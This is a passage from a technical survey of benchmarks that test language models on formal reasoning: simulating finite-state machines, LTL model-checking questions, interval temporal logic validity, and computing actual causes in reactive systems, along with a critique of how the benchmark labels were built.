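The prompt calls the trace an input sequence, but each entry also shows the outputs, so the model can copy the input and the values of g₀ and g₁ from the trace. It must leave out other signals, such as ack₀, which appear in the entry but not in the transition's output. The trace doesn't include the next state, so the model must look up the line that matches the current state and input, then carry the result forward to the next step. The visible outputs may also help the model detect an error in its state tracking, if they don't match the line it has selected. Holzer and colleagues' prompts for training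 models are stricter, because they list only the inputs.

The two metrics cover the output and the next state, but not the input. Step accuracy is the share of steps in a trace where both are exactly right, averaged over all traces. Exact match is the share of traces where every step is right.

### How errors add up

A high step accuracy can still mean that many traces contain an error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest case. If each of N steps fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

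(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN).

At 96% per step, ten steps all succeed with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, and 15 steps with about 54%.

Half of the 1,500 test samples have traces of three to six steps, and the other half have longer ones. Holzer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and four DeepSeek configurations. Step accuracy ranges from 75.3% to 96.0%, with DeepSeek configurations at both ends. The last column below shows the highest exact match that the formula allows at each step accuracy, given minimum trace lengths of three steps for one half and seven for the other.

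| Configuration (2026) | Step accuracy | Exact match | Highest exact match with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3% | 36.2% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 78.6% | 41.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 77.8% | 77.4% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.0% | 88.0% | 81.8% |

All four exceed the limit, so their errors cluster in some traces. One likely reason is that a wrong state can cause further errors. Another is that an unparsed reply scores zero for the whole trace.

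The second reason probably explains the result for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning. The 22.6% of traces that it didn't get entirely right add only 0.4 points to its step accuracy, so on average it got credit for less than 2% of their steps. If it had made a mistake partway through a trace, it would have got credit for the earlier steps. On the cause questions about the same traces, the program could parse 77.8% of its replies. When the model gave a readable answer, its simulation seems to have been nearly always perfect. Without reasoning, the model has almost the same step accuracy, but it made real mistakes in many more traces.

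Some details of the evaluation are inconsistent. Holzer and colleagues write that all models answered the same 1,500 samples, but their comparison of scoring rules for the cause questions lists 500 for several models in the table. This makes little difference to precision. For an exact match of 88%, the margin of error is about 3 points with 500 samples and 1.6 with 1,500. Differences between runs are larger. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning scored 66.9% on step accuracy with the full list of transitions in the prompt, 11 points below the main result.

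Small models can learn the task. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.5% before training and 75.0% after training on a mixture of TempoBench samples and mathematics problems. That is about the level of DeepSeek V3, though Qwen was tested on machines that were also in its training data.

### Finding the rule and keeping the state

Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, measure separately two abilities that SIM combines. Their machines use everyday words as states and actions. For example, the action "red" moves the machine from "cat" to "desk". In each turn the model receives an action and replies with the new state. Turn accuracy measures whether the reply follows from the model's own previous state, even if that state was wrong. Task accuracy measures whether the model is still on the correct path. SIM's step accuracy is closer to task accuracy because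 its answer key always follows the true run.

The number of steps a wrong state affects in SIM depends on the machine. In the seven-state arbiter, states 3 and 4 have the same next state for every input, so a model that confuses them gets at most two steps wrong before returning to the correct path. In other machines, the wrong path may never rejoin the correct one.

In theory, turn accuracy should not suffer from earlier mistakes, but Samiei and colleagues found that it declined over time in the smaller Qwen models. They attribute this to the errors accumulating in the conversation. Models also had trouble looking up the right rule. Both Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better with 40 states and two actions than with two states and 40 actions, although each machine had 80 transitions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash was at 100% with two actions and about 50% with 40. With 40 actions,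 the model has to pick one rule from 40 similar ones. Holzer and colleagues found that SIM accuracy hardly depended on the machine's structure, but their machines average only three or four transitions per state, so they mostly don't test this kind of search.

Writing down intermediate states helps models a lot. When Samiei and colleagues gave a model two actions per turn and asked only for the final state, performance fell sharply, but it largely recovered when the model could reason in writing first. *WMIP* (2026) tested 18 models without written steps, and their accuracy fell as the number of updates grew. SIM requires the answer to include the state after every step, so even a model without a reasoning mode writes down the intermediate states.

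*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) also suggests that models understand the task better than they carry it out. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the wrong answers of four models from 1 to 5. The ratings for understanding automata terms (3.65 to 4.26) were higher than those for applying the transition rules (3.21 to 3.77). A typical failure was losing track of the current state in long traces. But the ratings are weak evidence because DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the four models and gave itself the highest marks on both criteria.

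### Longer runs

TempoBench traces have at most 15 steps, and several tests show much lower accuracy on longer tasks. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), the share of steps that models carried out correctly in arithmetic procedures fell from 94.7% for 5-step procedures to 36.1% for 95-step ones. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) tested four models on 116 random Turing machines, which add an unlimited tape to a finite set of states. They asked for one transition at a time and stopped at the first mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 transitions on.

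Extrapolating from short traces with the formula above would probably overestimate accuracy on longer ones. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with a single correct output. They rejected the assumption of independent errors for every model and task. Accuracy fell faster than exponentially with length and collapsed around a characteristic point, which they call the accuracy cliff.

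Newer models can handle far longer sequences, but only for some kinds of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, in which a model must work out the final values of several variables after up to 64,000 assignments. The problems come in four classes of increasing difficulty. In the first, variables keep their initial values, and in the second, new constants can overwrite them. In the third, updates add a number to a variable's current value, wrapping around to zero at some maximum, and in the fourth, they swap variables. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on the first two classes but fell to chance on the other two as inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

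LTL can express exactly the patterns in the second class, but synthesis from an LTL specification can produce a machine that belongs to the third class and is harder to track than its specification. One example is the arbiter that passes the resource on when the other client makes a request. It switches state whenever both clients make a request, so during a series of such steps its state depends on whether their number is odd or even. Keeping track of this is easy over 15 steps, but much longer traces of the same small arbiter could be difficult even for models that do well on SIM.

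## Yes-or-no questions labelled by a model checker

SIM questions are about one run of a machine, but a yes-or-no question can cover every run by asking whether a formula holds on all of them. A model checker can answer such a question for any finite-state system, so a benchmark builder can skip synthesis. A program generates a random transition system and a random formula, and the checker's answer becomes the label.

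Tang and Belle (2024), in *LTLBench*, built 2,000 problems this way at the University of Edinburgh. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. A program draws a random directed graph. Each node is an event, and an arrow means that one event can follow another. An event with no outgoing arrow repeats forever.
2. The program builds a random LTL formula about these events with a fixed number of operators. It uses "next", "always", "eventually", "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", but not "until".
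3. It picks a random start event and writes the graph and the formula as code for NuSMV, a model checker. NuSMV returns "true" if every run satisfies the formula and "false" otherwise.
4. Templates turn the graph and the formula into English.

### One item from graph to label

Tang and Belle's example graph has three events. Event1 can lead to event2 or event3, event3 can lead to event1 or event2, and event2 repeats forever. The system starts in event3.

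Their generator can produce the formula G(event1 → F event2), which means "whenever event1 happens, event2 happens sooner or later". It builds the formula from the inside out, starting with F event2, then putting "event1 →" in front, and then adding the G. The English version follows the same layers. Statement C1 is that event2 will eventually happen, C2 is that event1 implies C1, and C3 is that C2 always holds. The language model has to classify C3 as true or false.

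To find the label, we look for a run that violates the formula. The system can alternate between event3 and event1 forever, so that event1 happens and event2 never does. One such run is enough to make the label "false". If coin flips decided each step, the system would almost certainly reach event2 eventually, but the truth of an LTL formula doesn't depend on probabilities.

The code that Tang and Belle printed in 2024 would give the opposite label. It has one line for each arrow:

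```
state = event1 : event2;
state = event1 : event3;
```

NuSMV reads such a list from top to bottom and applies the first line whose condition is true, so it never uses the second line. To allow both successors, the code needs a set, as in `state = event1 : {event2, event3}`. In the printed version, event3 always leads to event1 and event1 always leads to event2. The system therefore has only one run (event3, event1, event2, event2, and so on), and the formula is true on it. If Tang and Belle generated all their labels with code like this, a model that understood the English description correctly would be marked wrong wherever a missing transition changes the answer.

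The English was also a problem, because "event2 can happen" after event1 doesn't mean that anything must happen. A later revision of LTLBench puts the alternatives into one sentence, with the wording that one of them "must happen". The labels fit this wording only if the code lists the successors as a set.

### Scores and guessing

The 2,000 problems have three events and three operators each, and half of the labels are "true". In 2024 Tang and Belle told six models to answer without writing out their reasoning first. Qwen 72B scored 60%, Llama 3 70B 59%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 56%, Gemma 7B 55%, and Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B 54% each. With 2,000 problems, the margin of error is about two points, so all six did better than chance, but not by much.

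Guessing alone gives 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2.

An accuracy of 60% then corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, and 54% to knowing 8%. On SIM, a model is unlikely to guess a full sequence of states correctly. A benchmark builder who wants to keep yes-or-no questions can ask several about the same graph and give credit only if all the answers are right. With five independent questions, a model that guesses gets credit one time in 32.

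These six models are several generations behind those of late 2026. The revision covers twelve models, including GPT-5-Mini and DeepSeek-Reasoner, and five prompting methods. One method shows the model a worked solution before the question. Another, least-to-most prompting, has the model break the problem into smaller parts, then gives it this breakdown with the question. Tang and Belle limited replies to 2,000 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions before the answer. They found that accuracy changes with the number of operators and events.

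### Formulas that are true for trivial reasons

Tang and Belle illustrate their pipeline with the formula event1 → G F event2. It looks similar to the one above, but the G is no longer at the front, so "event1" refers only to step 0. The system starts in event3, so event1 is false at step 0 and the implication is true whatever follows the arrow. NuSMV would also return "true" for event1 → false.

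Verification engineers call this vacuity. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for writing formal specifications, checks for it because a model checker can pass a specification that asserts nothing. In a reasoning test, vacuity lets a language model give the right label after misinterpreting the system. On this graph, a model might infer that every run ends in event2, which would lead to the correct answer, "true", even though the system can alternate between the other two events.

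The generator produces many such items. It keeps only one formula for each number of operators to build on, so when it joins two one-operator parts into a three-operator formula, both parts are the same. This explains an odd problem in Tang and Belle's paper, where C1 and C2 both state that event2 always happens and C3 states that C1 and C2 both hold. If the connective is "if … then" instead of "and", the result has the form φ → φ, which is true on every graph.

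The description of the algorithm is detailed enough to estimate how common trivial items are. Suppose that the generator makes each choice with equal probability and that the formula has three operators. Then the following cases need no information about the arrows:

| Form of the formula | When it is trivial | Share of formulas |
|---|---|---|
| φ → φ | always | 3/63 |
| event → ψ | the event is not the start event | 2/63 |
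| ψ → event | the event is the start event | 1/63 |
| event ∧ ψ, or ψ ∧ event | the event is not the start event | 4/63 |
| event ∨ ψ, or ψ ∨ event | the event is the start event | 2/63 |

Together they make up 12/63, or 19%, and the true figure is higher because a trivial part can also sit deeper inside a formula. A model that answered this 19% correctly and guessed the rest would score just under 60%, about the same as the best model in 2024. A score of 60% is therefore no evidence that a model can follow the arrows. This doesn't prove that the models succeeded on the trivial items in particular, and balancing the labels may have changed the share of trivial items.

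A builder can filter out many of these formulas with the same model checker. If a formula holds on a graph that has every possible arrow and allows every start event, it holds on all graphs with those events. If its negation holds there, the formula is false on all of them. The second check would catch one of the worked solutions in the revised prompts, which asks whether event2 and event3 will ever happen at the same step, even though the system is only ever in one event at a time. Deciding whether an LTL formula is always true is PSPACE-complete in general, as *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (2026) notes, but it is easy with three operators and three events.

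*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) applies a filter of this kind and keeps 897 distinct formulas that are satisfiable and non-trivial. The formulas are meant to test translation from English into LTL, so they are not paired with graphs. In a benchmark with graphs, a sensible formula can still be trivial on a particular graph. For example, event1 → G F event2 is trivially true when the system starts in event3. The test for contradictory assumptions also detects this. If the verdict is still "true" after the part following the arrow is replaced with "false", the original part did not affect the verdict.

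### Validity in interval temporal logic

Bellodi, Casavecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the (In)Ability of LLMs to Reason in Interval Temporal Logic*, give a language model a formula without a graph and ask whether the formula is valid, meaning true in every possible situation.

In interval temporal logic, a statement such as p holds on an interval [x, y] with x < y, rather than at a single step. The formula ⟨B⟩p means that p holds on some shorter interval with the same start as the current one, ⟨E⟩p that it holds on some shorter interval with the same end, and ⟨D⟩p that it holds on some interval strictly inside the current one. The formula ⟨B⟩⟨E⟩p ↔ ⟨D⟩p is valid, because shortening an interval at the end and then at the start leaves an interval strictly inside the original.

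When time consists of the natural numbers, as it does in this benchmark, no algorithm can decide validity for the full logic. Bellodi and colleagues therefore don't generate random formulas and check them afterwards. They start from known valid formulas and derive new ones with three rules:

- Substitution replaces a letter throughout a valid formula with any other formula.
- Generalization puts an operator meaning "on all intervals related in this way" in front of a valid formula.
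- Modus ponens derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ.

To get formulas with the opposite label, they negate half of the results. A "not" at the front would reveal the label, so they put a double negation in front of the other half, then push the negations inward to a random depth in both halves. The test has 1,000 valid formulas and 1,000 contradictory ones, which are false in every situation.

They gave the formulas to five models with nine different prompts. Some prompts explained the logic, some included solved examples, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The first three columns of figures are averages over the nine prompts.

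| Model (2025) | Accuracy on valid formulas | Accuracy on contradictory formulas | Overall | Overall with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 90% | 57% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 43% | 91% | 67% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 40% | 88% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 55% | 80% | 67% | 72% |

All five models tend to answer "invalid". The bias was strongest in DeepSeek Chat V3 with two of the nine prompts. One of these described the logic in full and told the model not to explain its reasoning. With this prompt, the model got almost all the contradictory formulas right but only 5% of the valid ones, for an overall accuracy of 53%. If the test had contained nine contradictory formulas for every valid one, the model would have scored about 90% with the same behavior. Balanced labels prevent such inflated scores, and separate figures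 for the two labels reveal the bias. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, the model recognized 54% of the valid formulas.

Bellodi and colleagues write that their labels are "guaranteed correct by construction", but this is true only if the starting formulas are valid, and two of the examples they list are not valid on the natural numbers. One is ⟨B⟩⟨B⟩p ↔ ⟨B⟩p. Suppose p holds only on [0, 1]. On [0, 2], ⟨B⟩p is true because [0, 1] is a shorter interval with the same start. But ⟨B⟩⟨B⟩p is false because it would need an interval that starts at 0 and is shorter than [0, 1]. The other is ⟨A⟩⟨A⟩⟨A⟩p ↔ ⟨A⟩⟨A⟩p, where ⟨A⟩ moves to an interval that starts where the current one ends. Both formulas would be valid if there were always another point in time between any two.

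Formulas derived from these two may be wrongly labelled "valid", in which case a model that correctly answers "invalid" is marked wrong. This could explain some of the apparent bias, but not the gap between 5% and the 54% that DeepSeek Chat V3 scored on the same formulas.

The test is also easier than deciding validity in general, because it leaves out formulas that are true in some situations and false in others. A model can so evaluate the formula in any one situation, such as one in which no letter holds on any interval, and the formula is valid if it comes out true there and contradictory if it comes out false. This may partly explain why Llama 4 Maverick still scored 80% on 100 short formulas from fragments of the logic in which validity is undecidable. Bellodi and colleagues attribute its high scores to the formulas being short and shallow, and see essentially no difference between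 complexity classes. But the model scored 95% on the easiest class, and a 15-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce with 100 formulas each.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

In *Model Checking Using Large Language Models*, Batsakis, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2025) read language models' full answers to 15 problems that model checkers can solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nine, GPT-4 seven and Gemini five. Most of the problems are puzzles, such as a Sudoku and a water-jug problem, and only two involve temporal logic.

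A model can correctly answer "no" for the wrong reason, as one of the puzzles shows. A table has two places for boxes. A blue box sits on a red one in one place, and a green box stands alone in the other. The task is to build a stack with blue at the bottom, green in the middle and red on top. Gemini correctly answered that this is impossible, but its reason was that three stacked boxes don't fit on a table with room for two. That reason is wrong because a stack takes up only one place. The task is impossible because the blue box is in the middle of the stack whenever a place on the table is free. Batsakis and colleagues accepted Gemini's answer to this part of the problem.

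The two temporal problems concern a NuSMV program in which two processes share a resource. They never use it at the same time, but one can wait forever while the other keeps taking it. GPT-4 got both properties right and explained the second correctly. Gemini wrongly argued that a waiting process will eventually get its turn. Batsakis and colleagues still counted the problem as solved, because Gemini had written the right formula and a model checker could have produced the verdict from it. For the LTL version, Gemini gave only the formulas and recommended a model checker. All three models therefore have full marks on the temporal problems, although Gemini never gave a correct verdict on the second property.

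Tang and Belle also read their models' reasoning, but only for wrong answers, so they can't tell how many of the right answers came from sound reasoning. One error they print may be partly due to the question's wording. The system starts in event1, then moves to event3 and then to event2. The model has to judge the statement that event3 happens and that, at some point, event2 comes next. The label is "false" because the formula requires event3 at step 0, but the model answered "true" because event3 happens at step 1. Unless the prompt explains that "happens" on its own refers to step 0, the model's answer is based on a reasonable reading of the English.

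Benchmark builders could learn more from each question by requiring the language model to give a violating run when a formula fails, as a model checker does. For G(event1 → F event2), the run would be "event3, event1, repeat". A program can check that each step follows an arrow and that the run violates the formula. The answer "true" has no similarly short proof, so a language model could still guess it.

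### Random graphs and synthesized controllers

Random graphs take almost no compute to generate. Their size doesn't depend on what a synthesis tool can handle, so a builder can choose the number of events freely. LTLBench uses only three events, with arrows only between different events. That allows 64 graphs with three possible start events each, or 192 combinations, so most of the variety in its 2,000 problems comes from the formulas. Nine events would allow 2⁷² graphs, far more than any test could use.

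The machines in TempoBench come from only seven specifications, but engineers or researchers wrote these for a purpose, such as sharing a resource fairly. That purpose makes some formulas worth checking, for example whether every request gets a grant. On a random graph, no formula matters more than any other, and a good score is weak evidence of how well a model would analyse a real controller. However, when the events are called event1 and event2, a model can't rely on knowing what arbiters usually do.

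It is unclear how much familiar content affects the answers. *Always, Sometimes & LLMs*, a study from Roskilde University, reports similar performance on temporal logic questions with meaningful and meaningless statements. Solved examples in the prompt made the most difference, and nested operators caused difficulty. If this similarity holds more widely, the lack of purpose in random graphs matters less for the scores than for what we can infer from them about practical work.

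Builders can also combine the two approaches, as the RERS organizers do when they model check further formulas on a synthesized machine. Another advantage of a synthesized machine over LTLBench's graphs is that it separates inputs from outputs. An LTLBench graph contains only events that follow one another, so builders can't use it to ask which input was responsible for an output.

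## Computing which inputs caused an output

A program needs an exact definition of "cause" to compute which input caused an output. Under the simplest definition, the but-for test common in law, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. A program can apply this test to a Mealy machine by changing one input, running the machine again and comparing the outputs.

### Actual causality

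The but-for test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. Suppose a lamp is lit if its main supply or its backup supply is on, and the backup comes on only when the main supply is off. The main supply is on, so the backup is off. If the main supply had been off, the backup would have come on and the lamp would still be lit. Under the but-for test, the main supply is therefore not a cause of the light, even though it alone is powering the lamp.

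Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causality, meaning causality in one particular case, that handles such examples. It describes the case with variables and has an equation for each variable that depends on others. In a later version by Halpern, a set of variables X, with the values they actually have, is a cause of an effect if

1. the variables have these values and the effect occurs,
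2. the effect would not occur if the variables in X had certain other values, possibly while some variables outside X keep their actual values regardless of their equations, and
3. no proper subset of X meets conditions 1 and 2.

The variables that keep their actual values in condition 2 form a contingency. In the lamp example, the contingency is that the backup stays off. Turning off the main supply then makes the lamp go dark, so the main supply is a cause after all. Condition 3 keeps irrelevant variables, such as the color of the lampshade, out of the cause.

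Under this definition, an effect can oddly count as its own cause. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) applies the definition to a case with three variables, in which f and m are true and l is false. The letters match Halpern and Pearl's standard example of a forest fire, which starts if lightning strikes or someone drops a match. The causes of the fire are the match and the fire itself, which counts because the effect would not occur without it. Restricting causes to inputs avoids this.

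The but-for test is still used because it is simpler. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) considers causes with and without contingencies for real-time systems, where either an action or a delay can cause a violation.

### Causes as sets of input sequences

Halpern and Pearl's definition is for finite settings, but a controller can run forever. *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines causes and effects as properties of traces. An effect is a set of output sequences, such as all those with g₂ at step 2. A cause is a set of input sequences, such as all those with r₂ at step 0. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this definition and presents CORP (Causes for Omega-Regular Properties), a tool that computes causes. Omega-regular properties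 are those that a Büchi automaton can express, including every property that can be written in LTL.

The definition compares input sequences by their differences from the actual one. A sequence σ′ is at least as close as σ if σ changes every input that σ′ changes, at the same steps. For example, changing r₂ only at step 0 is closer than changing it at steps 0 and 1, but neither closer nor farther than changing it only at step 1.

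Leaving contingencies aside for now, a set C of input sequences is a cause of an effect E if

1. the actual input sequence is in C and E occurs on the actual trace,
2. for every input sequence outside C, there is one at least as close that is also outside C and on which E fails, and
3. no proper subset of C meets conditions 1 and 2.

There may be no closest sequences outside C, so Condition 2 does not simply refer to them. Suppose that client 1 makes a request at every step, each request gets a grant at once, and the effect is that g₁ occurs infinitely often. Preventing this effect requires removing all but finitely many requests, and keeping one more request always gives a closer sequence that still prevents it.

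In condition 3, a smaller set of input sequences means a stricter requirement on the inputs, not a shorter one. Suppose an output is true exactly when inputs a and b are both true, and both are currently true. The set "a is true" meets conditions 1 and 2, because the output would be false without a. But the set "a and b are both true" also meets them and is smaller, so it is the cause. Under Halpern's definition, where condition 3 keeps the number of variables small, a and b would be two separate causes.

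Holzer and colleagues summarize condition 2 more loosely, requiring only that the effect fail under some change of the inputs. Read literally, this would make the entire actual input sequence the cause of almost everything, because the smallest set containing the actual sequence contains only that sequence, and the effect usually fails on some other sequence. The comparison by closeness in condition 2 rules this out. If a sequence differs from the actual one only in an irrelevant input, the effect still occurs on it, so C must include it.

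In reactive systems, according to *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022), a contingency resets outputs on the changed trace to their values on the original trace. This puts the machine in a different state, from which it continues as usual. If the original trace ends in a loop, a finite-state machine called the counterfactual automaton can represent all the runs that these resets make possible. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* expresses both this definition and Halpern's in one logic and finds that they differ slightly.

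### How CORP computes a cause

Earlier algorithms could check a proposed cause or search for one by enumerating candidates, but the search was complete only for a small class of effects. CORP constructs the cause directly, which is possible because only one candidate satisfies the three conditions.

To see why, let D be the set of input sequences for which the effect fails on some sequence at least as close to the actual inputs. By condition 2, every sequence outside C must be in D. Condition 3 requires C to be as small as possible, so C should exclude all of D. This choice meets condition 2, because any sequence on which the effect fails is itself in D. It also meets condition 1, because the effect occurs on the actual inputs and no other sequence is as close to them as they are to themselves. The cause therefore consists of exactly the input sequences not in D.

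The construction follows the same argument:

1. Combine the machine with an automaton for the negated effect, as in model checking. The result accepts the input sequences on which the effect fails.
2. Build an automaton for D. It reads a sequence σ and guesses a second sequence σ′ step by step. It checks that σ′ changes only inputs that σ changes too, and that the automaton from step 1 accepts σ′.
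3. Take the complement of this automaton. It accepts exactly the sequences in C.

The automaton in step 2 compares σ′ with the actual inputs, so it has to store the actual trace. It can do this if the trace ends in a loop. Replacing the machine in step 1 with the counterfactual automaton includes contingencies. Complementing takes the most computation, because the complement of a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the original.

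If the effect holds on every input sequence, D is empty and C contains every sequence. The effect then has no cause among the inputs, and TempoBench's answer key records this as "no constraints".

### Causal sets and Algorithm 1

In TempoBench's cause task, MIN, the answers are causal sets of input literals rather than automata. For an output at step t, the candidates are all input literals on the trace from step 0 to step t, each tied to its time step. A set of candidates is sufficient if every input sequence that agrees with the trace on those literals produces the same output at step t. A sufficient set is causal if no proper subset of it is sufficient. Because the candidates go back to step 0, an input can belong to a causal set even if the output comes many steps later.

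If we again leave out contingencies, an input sequence is in CORP's cause if the effect still occurs under every combination of the changes that the sequence makes. In other words, the inputs it leaves unchanged are sufficient for the effect. CORP's cause is therefore all the causal sets joined with "or".

In the first version of TempoBench, Algorithm 1 is a loop that calls CORP for each step, with that step's output as the effect. The revision still names CORP as the tool but prints a different Algorithm 1. For each step t, it

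1. takes the output at step t,
2. changes one input condition at step t and leaves the other inputs as they were,
3. adds the condition to the set for step t if the output at step t is now different, and
4. minimizes the set after trying every condition.

This procedure can depart from the definition of a causal set in two ways. It considers only inputs from the same step as the output, so it misses every input that influenced the output by changing the machine's state earlier. It also changes only one condition at a time, so it misses inputs that can substitute for each other. The minimization removes nothing, because the procedure has already found each condition in the set to be necessary on its own.

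### The seven-state arbiter

Holzer and colleagues publish the labels for an eight-step trace of the seven-state arbiter, the machine whose random walks soon stay within states 3 to 6. Its 16 transitions follow three patterns:

| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 if neither try₀ nor try₁; 2 if only try₁; 3 if only try₀; 4 if both |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 5 if not try₀; 6 if try₀ |
| 5 or 6 | 3 if not try₁; 4 if try₁ |

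The output depends only on the current state. States 1 to 4 all output g₁ and differ in the acknowledgements: state 1 outputs neither ack₀ nor ack₁, state 2 only ack₁, state 3 only ack₀, and state 4 both. The trace is as follows:

| Step | State | Input that selects the transition | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not try₀, try₁ | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | try₀ | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | try₁ | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | try₀ | 6 |
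| 4 | 6 | try₁ | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | not try₀ | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | try₁ | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | not try₀ | 5 |

The last output comes from state 4 at step 7 and consists of g₁, ack₀ and ack₁. To find its causes, we can work backwards:

- **Step 7.** Both transitions out of state 4 have the same output, so the inputs at this step don't matter.
- **Step 6.** The machine is in state 5 and moves to state 4 because try₁ is true. Otherwise it would move to state 3, and ack₁ would be missing from the last output. The value of try₀ has no influence here.
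- **Steps 0 to 5.** At every even step from step 2 on, the machine is in state 5 or 6, whatever the earlier inputs were. Both states lead to state 4 if try₁ is true, so none of the earlier inputs matter.

The only causal set is {try₁ at step 6}. Two inputs over eight steps allow 65,536 input sequences. In half of them try₁ is true at step 6, and all of these have the same last output as the trace. In the other half the machine is in state 3 at step 7. CORP's definition gives the same result, because D contains exactly the sequences in which try₁ is false at step 6.

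The published labels match this result, with try₁ at step 6 and "no constraints" at the other seven steps. However, Algorithm 1, as printed in the revision, would return "no constraints" for every step of every trace of this machine. All transitions out of a state share one output, so changing an input never changes the output at the same step. At step 6, for example, changing try₁ changes the next state but not the output at that step.

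The labels also depend on which output serves as the effect. Holzer and colleagues explain the label at step 6 by noting that flipping try₁ alters "downstream outputs". But flipping try₁ at step 0 does so too, since it would put the machine in state 1 instead of state 2 and remove ack₁ from the output at step 1. Step 0 can have the label "no constraints" only if the effect is the last output. Other effects on the same trace have other causes:

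| Effect | Causal set |
|---|---|
| Whole output at step 7 | try₁ at step 6 |
| ack₁ at step 7 | try₁ at step 6 |
| g₁ at step 7 | no constraints |
| Whole output at step 1 | not try₀ and try₁, both at step 0 |

The grant at step 7 has no cause among the inputs because states 3 and 4 both output g₁. If someone asks why client 1 got the grant at step 7, the correct answer is that the client would have got it anyway.

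### Redundant causes

All the definitions that look beyond a single step agree on the last output of the seven-state arbiter, because only one input matters. They come apart when two inputs are each enough on their own. Suppose that an output is true when a or b is true, and that both are true now. If we change a, the output stays true because of b, and the other way round. The answer then depends on the definition:

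| Definition | Cause of the output |
|---|---|
| But-for test on single inputs, as in Algorithm 1 | neither a nor b |
| Minimal sufficient set | {a}, and equally {b} |
| Earlier versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition | a is a cause, and so is b |
| Halpern's later version | a and b together |
| CORP | the property "a or b" |

Suppose the output is "`a` or `b`" and both inputs are true. Earlier versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition count `a` as a cause because they allow `b` to be set to false, and the output then depends on `a`. Halpern's later version only allows `b` to be held at its actual value, true, so the output becomes false only if both inputs change. CORP's answer fits the later version.

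Holzer and colleagues describe the minimal causal set as equivalent to the set of inputs whose change would alter the output. This is false for "a or b" when both inputs are true. Changing either input alone doesn't alter the output, so the set of such inputs is empty. But the empty set is not sufficient to make the output true, because the output is false when both inputs are false.

Let N be the set of inputs that each alter the output when changed alone. Every sufficient set contains all of N, because changing an omitted member of N would alter the output even though every input in the set kept its value. Conversely, if an input is not in N, all the other inputs together are sufficient, so at least one causal set omits it. N is therefore the set of inputs common to all causal sets. Holzer and colleagues' statement is true when there is only one causal set, as for the last output of the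 seven-state arbiter. When there are two or more, N is smaller than each of them.

Redundant inputs can also occur at different steps. The arbiter with states A and B keeps granting the resource to one client until the other makes a request. It starts in state A. Suppose that client 2 makes a request at steps 0 and 1 and client 1 makes none. The machine moves to state B after step 0 and stays there, so client 2 gets the grant at step 2. Either of client 2's requests would have been enough to produce this grant.

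Removing either request alone changes nothing. Without the one at step 0, the machine would still move to B after step 1. Without the one at step 1, it would already be in B. But a request from client 1 at step 1 would have moved the machine back to A. N therefore contains only "not r₁ at step 1", so it explains the grant to client 2 without mentioning any request from client 2. There are two causal sets:

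- {r₂ at step 0, not r₁ at step 1}
- {r₂ at step 1, not r₁ at step 1}

CORP's cause is (r₂ ∨ X r₂) ∧ X ¬r₁, which means that client 2 makes a request at step 0 or step 1 and client 1 makes none at step 1.

An answer key with one list of literals per step has trouble representing this. If it lists r₂ at both steps, it contains more than either causal set, and if it lists r₂ at only one of them, it rejects an equally valid answer. Holzer and colleagues acknowledge that there can be more than one causal set when two inputs are interchangeable at a step. Their key stores the alternatives, but the main score accepts only the first. Accepting any of them raised the score only slightly, by at most 2.6 percentage points in the 76 configurations they evaluated. This small increase doesn't show how many labels have alternatives, because an alternative affects the score only if a model gives it.

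Someone who follows the run step by step might object to all of these answers, because at step 1 the machine is already in state B, where it ignores r₂. On this view, the second request did nothing and the first alone caused the grant. Halpern's later definition supports this view if the model includes a variable for whether the machine switches from A to B at step 1. In the actual run, the machine does not switch at that step. If we keep the variable at its actual value and remove the request at step 0, the machine stays in A and client 2 gets no grant at step 2, so the first request is a cause and the second is not.

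Contingencies that reset only outputs do not produce this result. If we remove the first request and reset the grants at step 1 to their actual values, the machine is in state B at step 1, and client 2 still gets its grant at step 2.
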